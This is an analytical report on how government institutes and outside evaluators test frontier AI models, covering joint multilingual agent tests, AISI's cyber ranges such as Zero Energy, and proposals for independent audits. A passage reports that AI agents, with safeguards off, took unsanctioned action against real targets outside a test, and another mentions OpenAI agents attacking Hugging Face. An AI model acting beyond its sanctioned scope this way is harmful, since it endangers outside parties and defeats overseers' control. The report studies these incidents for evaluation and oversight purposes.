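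Singapore ran the main tests on its Moonshot platform. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark. The institutes divided translation and transcript grading by language, and two further models graded the same transcripts.

Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed between 14% and 35%. These pass rates do not measure safety alone, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or was unable to carry it out. Agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

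Poor ability can also make an agent do less harm. The Canadian institute's staff found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but did not complete it, because they could not use the translated tools properly. The staff expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Comparisons between languages are also statistically uncertain. Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, with one run in each language. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +21 percentage points. A paired comparison of the same tasks might narrow the interval.

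Different people also graded different languages. In doubtful cases, some tended to choose pass or fail, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to assess. The pass rate counts these tasks in the denominator, so a cautious grader can lower it. Differences in pass rates between languages may therefore be partly due to differences in how the institutes graded. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading in English, but the institutes did not have several teams grade every language.

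Replacing people with models would not have solved this. UK AISI reports that the two grading models' verdicts differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and were usually more lenient. In one case, a person marked a request to move money out of stolen accounts as malicious, but the grading models treated it as harmless.

France and South Korea also tried changes to the method. The French institute wrote a version of the grading prompt without the step in which the model identified the type of task, since the organisers already knew it. South Korea ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant difference in its behaviour.

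### What happened when three institutes ran the same cyber tests

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models (Model E and Model F) on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. US CAISI supplied the Cybench software, although the US did not take part. The UK proposed code that converted the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format.

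The three institutes first agreed a baseline of a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and command-line programs. They then divided the variations among themselves, changing one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
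| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | Added instructions on how to reason | No significant effect overall |
| Tools | Removed the Python or command-line tool | Slightly lower scores and much higher token use |
| Attempts | From one to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

Most of these effects were small compared with that of changing the benchmark. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks in the baseline for the prompt tests, which used a temperature of 1.0.

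The same temperature did not produce the same amount of randomness in both models, because two other sampling settings restricted Model F to the more probable words, while Model E had no such restriction. This may be why Model F was less sensitive to temperature. A disclosure record that gave only the temperature would omit the settings that probably explain the difference.

The published findings also contain a mistake on this point. The detailed results show that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, but the key findings of Seah and colleagues and the summary on AISI's website attribute the decline to Model F. The institutes withheld the models' names, so an outsider cannot find out which model got worse by rerunning the test.

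The finding on token limits may already be out of date. The institutes advise evaluators to set the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, which these models reached before one million tokens. Model E reached its limit on about 81% of failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model kept repeating unproductive steps. More capable models may make better use of extra tokens, as the later research on simulated cyberattacks suggests.

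Removing a tool was a limited test of how much a model depended on it, because the programs were still installed in the container. A model that had lost its Python tool could still start Python from the command line. A better test would have required the institutes to remove Python itself.

Reading the transcripts exposed faults that all three institutes could have missed by comparing only their scores. One Intercode prompt misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file that opened normally in a web browser but that the container could not download. A search for error messages suggested that environment problems had affected 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. These figures are rough because an error message such as "timeout" can also appear when the agent's own program is slow, and some affected tasks could still be solved by other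 means.

When institutes share software, an error in it can affect all their results. If three institutes run the same faulty task in the same container, their results can agree and still be wrong. Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in Inspect Evals could spread through the research community in the same way.

The exercise provides better evidence about settings than about whether different teams get the same score. The main statistical analysis covers the model, benchmark, temperature, tokens, tools and prompts, but has no term for the institute that ran the test. In a stronger check of reproducibility, several institutes would each build and run an evaluation separately, using only a written description, and then compare scores. That would cost more, but it could expose an incomplete description or a fault in one team's code.

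### Which institutes can repeat the work?

An institute can take part in a joint test without gaining the means to run one. Adan and colleagues examined the documented roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the third.

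Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote tasks and analysed results, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Canada translated material, graded answers and analysed transcripts. Kenya and Canada have very different incomes, so income alone does not explain which countries ran models. The public records cannot show whether either institute wanted to run models or could have done so.

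The division matters most where the scoring tools work badly. In the agent exercise, the grading models' scores differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya provided the Kiswahili expertise but did not control the grading models, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participating institute have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. As of November 2026, they had found no published joint exercise more recent than the 2025 test of agents.

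## What do government institutes publish about the models they test?

The Network did not name the models in its joint tests of agents. The institutes publish findings about particular models in their own separate reports. AISI often tests models before their public release, and sometimes with their safeguards switched off. Few others can test models this way, so the results are unusually hard for outsiders to repeat.

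### How AISI gets access to unreleased models

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. It depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That December, Google DeepMind expanded its collaboration with AISI through a memorandum of understanding on research. An agreement with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can cope with AI's effects.

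Despite these agreements, AISI may not get every new model in time. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the account to Kelly by publication.

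AISI kept its early access to OpenAI's models after the request. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. Still, the episode is a reason not to infer much when a model is missing from AISI's published results, since it may have done well, done badly, or never been available to AISI.

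Several groups can learn more from a test than the public does. The British government says that AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, which requires telling the companies what it found. Under a partnership signed in April 2024, the UK and US institutes are to test models jointly and share research insights and access to models. UK AISI also argued in October 2024 that state evaluators have a special ability to use national security information in their assessments. That information may improve the assessments, but a public report is unlikely to contain it, so readers may see a conclusion without all the evidence for it.

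### Reports on named models

AISI's main publications on model capabilities differ in how specific they are:

| Date | Publication | Models | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joint report with the US institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested before release |
| December 2024 | Joint report with the US institute | o1 | Tested before release |
| December 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report | Models released from 2022 to October 2025 | Controlled tests, not real-world use |
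| April 2026 | Post on cyber capabilities | Claude Mythos Preview, with older models for comparison | Larger token budget for Mythos Preview than for some older models |
| May 2026 | Posts on cyber capabilities | GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview | Simulated networks without active defences |
| July 2026 | Comparison of open-weight and closed models | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and others | Simulated networks without active defenders |
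| July 2026 | Joint assessment with US CAISI | Kimi K3 | Preliminary; cyber capabilities only |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy report | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards off; no internet |

In the two reports from 2024, "pre-deployment" refers to when the institutes tested the models, not when they published the results. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, and the report came out on November 19, so a customer who wanted to read the government's findings before using the model would have had to wait several weeks.

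AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the institute's first public analysis of trends in its results, drawing on evaluations since November 2023. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes these evaluations as controlled tests, not measurements of real-world use.

A trend is harder to check than a single score because every point on the line has its own configuration. In a mid-2026 study, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Two honest evaluators using different limits could therefore draw different trend lines for the same models.

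In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported results for models with unequal token budgets. AISI tests cyber capabilities partly on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. It gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while its results for two much older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, came from ten runs of up to 10 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit, so AISI expected a larger budget to raise its results further. Some of its lead over the older models may come from the tenfold difference in budget, though more tokens might have done little for models that had already stopped making progress. AISI disclosed the difference, so readers can take it into account.

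The same post includes a caveat about Mythos Preview's failure to complete a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would deal with industrial systems.

By May, UK AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular stage of its development). The newer checkpoint completed both of the institute's ranges, including Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not completed. Anyone who quotes AISI's result for "Claude Mythos Preview" therefore has to say which checkpoint was tested. If an outsider tests a later version and gets a different result, that does not show that either of AISI's posts was wrong.

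OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the ranges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that growing cyber capability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. That may be right, but the scores show only that two companies' models improved. To test the explanation, an outsider would need to know how the companies trained them.

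### How AISI's test conditions changed in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access in some of its cyber tests. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes 122 runs with seven models in late July. The agents could find tools online, as a real attacker would, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. In ten runs, agents took action against real targets outside the test, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

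AISI announced on October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation work could resume. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests.

These changes make it harder to compare results from before and after the pause. An agent without the internet cannot download a tool or look up documentation, which may lower its score. It also cannot find the answer online, so its successes are better evidence of its own ability. Measuring the combined effect would require running the same model on the same range under both conditions.

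Real-time monitors can also stop runs before they finish. A report has to state whether these runs count as failures, as it does for runs that crash.

### What the Zero Energy report discloses

AISI published Zero Energy, its most demanding cyber test so far, on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur calls Zero Energy itself "weakly defended," which understates what the models did.

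Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to obtain one particular administrator's credential from the research part of the network. The target was narrow, but it made success clear, without the doubt that arises when people or models grade an answer.

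AISI's technical report gives these results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | none |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, and AISI left that run out of the model's success rate. Counting it as a failure would lower the rate from 100% to 92%. This hardly changes the finding, but readers can make the adjustment only because AISI reported the interrupted run.

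Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100%. All the runs used the same network, so they are like 12 attempts at a single benchmark task. The interval therefore estimates how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed if AISI ran it again on this network, not the share of company networks it could break into.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is the report's best evidence of progress, because the models faced the same range. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would split this cleanly by chance in about one case in 364. To know how far behind Sol was, a reader also needs its number of attempts and the budget at which AISI stopped them, because a model that would have succeeded with another day's work would get the same zero as one that made no progress.

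AISI spends much of the technical report on the limits of the test:

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards | The public versions may refuse or stop the same work |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | The models did not have to avoid or outrun a security team |
| One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation | The network was easier to attack than one that uses them |
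| The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later | The result may not hold on a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | It differs from most organisations' networks |
| The internet was off | The models could not download tools or look up information |
| A router had the wrong settings | The models could reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended |

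Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the router error. Because of the error, the models began in a position that security testers call "assumed compromise", where the attacker is already partly inside. The runs therefore show that the two Astra models could reach the target from there, but are much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside, which was part of the original test. If Sol had the same advantage, its failures are stronger evidence of limited ability.

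AISI plans to correct the error and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This design is better because it will separate two abilities that the first version mixed together, but it also means the next version's results will not be directly comparable with these.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", arguing that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. This is reasonable as a claim about the models' abilities. But every completed run succeeded, so the success rate on this range cannot rise, and any improvement would have to appear as faster or cheaper runs, or on harder networks. Readers could also mistake the phrase for a claim about real attacks, where active defenders and working protections would make success less likely. AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker.

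Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a more limited conclusion in a companion post. According to Help Net Security, he wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. He added that the test did not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. His estimate is based partly on the weaknesses the NCSC commonly finds in real networks, which the Zero Energy results alone don't show.

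### Why did the press report five hours?

Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A median run took about 15 hours, according to the article.

Other accounts left out the explanation. The Jakarta Post correctly reported that the model "took just over five hours" to solve the test, but did not mention that this was the best of 12 runs. A reader would naturally take it for the usual time, but half the runs took at least 15.4 hours.

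The fastest time is also a poor figure for comparing models, because it depends on the number of runs. Another 12 runs could lower it but could not raise it. The median does not tend to fall as the number of runs grows.

The fastest run may still be worth publishing. Someone who can start many attempts at once needs only one to succeed, so a defender may care about the shortest time as well as the typical one. Pass@k is based on the same reasoning. But the $50 figure is misleading in this case, because nobody knows in advance which run will be fastest. Starting 12 runs together and stopping them all when the first finished would cost roughly $600 at that run's hourly rate.

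Tokens are a more reliable measure than hours for checking the result, since the same work takes longer when the service is busy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. At that rate, the count probably includes text the model read as well as text it wrote. The two usually have different prices, so a complete record would list them separately.

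The token count also shows how much the result depends on the token budget. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, the limit it used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on an earlier range, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have been failures, and probably all of them, judging by what the fastest run cost.

### What an outsider would need to repeat the test

The cost of running the model is a small obstacle. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. To reproduce the Zero Energy result, an outsider would also need:

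- a copy of the simulated network, with the same protections, updates and router error
- the exact version of the model that AISI tested, without its cyber safeguards
- the harness, the prompts, the tools on the starting machine and the level of reasoning effort
- the budget for each run and the rule for stopping it
- the result, time and token count of every run, including Sol's failures

Most people cannot obtain the second item, however much AISI discloses, because they only have access to the public version of the model, which has safeguards. If an outsider tried the same task with that version, it might refuse, which would not show whether AISI's result was right.

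Stopping rules are becoming more important as evaluators try to save money. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but two tasks in one evaluation may then have very different numbers of attempts. A reader who sees only the average number of attempts cannot work out how uncertain the results are.

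According to the technical report, the models devised experiments and built their own tools in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. This finding depends on the transcripts, not the score, so an outsider could dispute AISI's judgement only by reading them. But transcripts of successful attacks are the kind of material that the Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold, and that advice seems right here.

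A second government institute would be the most practical choice for an independent check. It could run the same range under its own harness, with staff cleared to read the transcripts. If the models succeeded again, AISI's software could not explain their success. The check would be stronger if the second institute also inspected the network before starting, since an exact copy would include any errors that AISI has not yet noticed.

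### Tests of open-weight models

Outsiders can check a government's claims more easily when the model is open-weight, although they still need the tasks and settings.

In July 2026, AISI and US CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. To interpret such a comparison, readers need to know whether the American models' safeguards were on, since refusals could make those models appear weaker than they are.

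An American agency may also have a conflict of interest when it compares American and Chinese models, given the national aims that NIST has stated for US participation in the Network. The British institute's involvement eases this concern a little, although the two governments are close allies. Publishing results for each task would help more, because anyone with the tasks and a copy of Kimi K3 could then check that model's half of the comparison.

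In another July report, AISI made a similar comparison but measured the gap in months. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A gap in months is easier to understand than a difference in scores, but it depends on which closed models the evaluator chooses and how often companies release them.

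Citing a delay of four to six months, Haigh predicted that open models with cyber capabilities comparable to those of GPT-6 Astra would probably appear during 2027. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, so simply adding the delay gives January to March 2027.

The July report is a reason to treat that date with caution. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its findings whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra's results on Zero Energy are an even later jump. Haigh's wording, which allows for the whole of 2027, fits the evidence better than a first-quarter forecast.

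## Who should check the results, and under what rules?

Repeating AISI's Zero Energy test requires a version of the model that OpenAI does not sell to the public. The main candidates for checking results that require such special access are government institutes, independent evaluators, and the developers themselves, who would be subject to disclosure duties and audit. All three can work alongside each other, but their supporters disagree about whose findings should be final and how much the public should see.

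### Government institutes

A government institute sells no model, so it has no commercial interest in a high score. It can keep a test set secret for years. NIST's new programme depends on such secrecy because, according to PYMNTS, it uses blind datasets. An institute's staff can also hold security clearances, which allow them to read transcripts containing working attacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI's tests of unreleased models found dozens of vulnerabilities, and argues that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

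The main objection is that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from AISI, the institute went 17 days without access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A 17-day gap could therefore cover the whole period in which AISI might have tested a model before its release.

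Legislation would solve part of the problem. Britain could require any company selling a model there to give AISI access to it, though a company might respond by releasing its models in Britain later than elsewhere. A British law also couldn't stop the American government from telling American companies to refuse that access.

AISI also chooses which results to publish, so readers can't tell whether they are seeing all of them. A publication rule would help and would not need new legislation. AISI could commit to publishing a score and its test conditions by a fixed date while keeping the dangerous details secret. ARC Prize already works to such a deadline. Under this rule, developers who share their models voluntarily might share fewer of them.

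Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could also help set the requirements for private firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service would then certify the firms that meet them. This would need less access to unreleased models, but the quality of the checks would depend on the firms.

### Independent evaluators

Several organisations, including Epoch AI, already rerun benchmarks on commercially available models, so a developer that wins over one of them will still have its results checked by the others. But they have difficulty when they need models or records that only the developer holds.

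In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for organisations that do this testing, responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. The letter calls for companies to embed several evaluation organisations and give them the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

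Most of the letter's other conditions concern independence:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- They have no other significant business with the company, and no payment depends on what they find.
- The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
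- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues even if they reach them.

Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, including Transluce, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and could gain work if companies accepted these conditions. The conditions are still reasonable, and most would limit the evaluators as well as the companies.

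The letter cites the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of such terms. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR describes the answers that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, gave about its work on GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, while AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard let readers see how rushed the work was, though it did not get SecureBio more time.

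Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare small evaluators that depend on AI companies for income with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced in September, raises a similar concern. Accenture's embedded evaluators have employee-like access to Anthropic, but NPR reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to other companies. The Forum's letter would rule out this arrangement if Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant.

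Refusing payment does not remove the pressure entirely. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their models, but it has disclosed that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is too weak to deal with such ties. Its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could close most of these gaps with better rules, such as a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company it has tested.

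Bak-Coleman's point about future access is more serious. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, and a disclosure form doesn't remove that reason while the developer decides whom to invite back.

Defenders of the current evaluators reply that the field is small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. A small field is a good reason to tolerate some personal ties, but not to let the developer choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body would solve the problem of future access only if it also assigned evaluators to models.

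### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

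The agreements cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards. None of the four organisations has been asked to confirm the scores in OpenAI's launch tables. The agreements still show what terms a leading developer will accept when outsiders want to see its private records and publish what they find.

For comparison, in an earlier trial from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the publication terms for that work. Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi, an AI newsletter, quotes Apollo's.

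| Arrangement | What the public gets | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, July–August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Redact sensitive information; the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo, four months | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
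| Transluce, six weeks | A report under Transluce's editorial control | Request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; the agreement bars results on internal-only models |

Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, which is the most important improvement since the summer. Readers will then know when a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot check. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

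OpenAI still has considerable control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects employees and the company from misquotation, but also lets OpenAI weaken a finding that depends on what an engineer said.

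Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Disagreements over redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive the unredacted findings. But the process includes no way to take a dispute to anyone outside the OpenAI organisation.

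The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public will not see the results.

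These terms meet only some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise, and Transluce controls its report. However, "other non-public information" is a much broader ground for redaction than the letter allows. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had originally proposed broader work, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer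 to technical help than to an outside check.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would give OpenAI less control over what the assessors examine. thezvi welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of Altman's promise. It quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI will go beyond the first terms.

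Evaluators also need enough time to make use of their access. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### Developers, under disclosure duties and audit

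Developers know their models best. They can test early versions and see everything that an outsider's transcripts may omit. They also pay for the computing. Outsiders have neither the staff nor the money to repeat every published result, so most scores will probably keep coming from developers. Apollo's argument against testing only the finished model also supports testing by developers, since only the developer is present throughout training.

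One objection to developers checking their own results is that they gain the most from a high score. In a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Developers say they want outside checks as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using them. But the commitments leave developers a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate". In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". If the developer decides what is relevant, readers can't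 know whether it left out an unwelcome finding.

Supporters of audit can answer this objection by pointing to company accounts. A business prepares its own accounts, and an auditor checks a sample of the entries against the underlying records. The same method would work for benchmark scores. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. If four rows in a table of that size were wrong, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. Checking 20 would raise the chance to 95%.

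Rerunning 20 benchmarks would be expensive, but an auditor could start by regrading the transcripts. An auditor inside the company could also look for runs that the developer did not report, which no outside rerun can reveal. The auditor needs the complete logs for this, not a selection that the developer has prepared.

Enron's accounts were audited by Arthur Andersen, so having an auditor does not guarantee reliable reporting. An audit of a developer's results would be convincing only if somebody else chose the auditor, or at least if the auditor did not depend on the developer for future work. The auditor would also need a disclosure standard to check the scores against. Without one, an auditor could confirm that a score is accurate even if the developer had left out the settings that explain it.

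### What the law requires

European rules mostly require developers to show their evaluation results to a regulator, without requiring them to share the results with anyone else.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be rigorous, which includes being reproducible. Other researchers and engineers should be able to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. This requirement applies to tests for systemic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, not to every coding or mathematics score that a company advertises.

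Companies that sign the Code send a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The report must explain how they ran and scored the evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. But they have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. An evaluation can therefore meet the Code's reproducibility requirement even if the public cannot repeat it.

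NPR notes that the Act itself only recommends outside evaluators, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that the Code requires independent assessments in some situations. There are exceptions, for example when a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on this question, which is covered in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

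Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI has no comparable powers. However, the Act protects the confidential information that the Commission collects, so the public will not necessarily learn more from a stronger regulator.

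In the United States, the six companies that signed the White House accord committed to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the commitment is voluntary. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, mainly concerns auditors. As drafted that year, it would have auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. This could help people decide whether to trust an auditor, but the bill would not require developers to publish their evaluation results.

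The main questions about Illinois's SB 315 are whether its duties cover evaluation results and whether the information goes to the public or only to officials. A state could require annual audits without making it any easier for a buyer to check a score.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Disclosure and occasional audits may be enough if developers' own scores are mostly accurate, but if those scores are usually too high, there is a much stronger case for having outsiders produce the scores that buyers rely on. The existing comparisons between developers' and outsiders' scores are too few to show which is true, and their results differ. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well below Anthropic's, while Artificial Analysis's score for Astra was slightly above OpenAI's.

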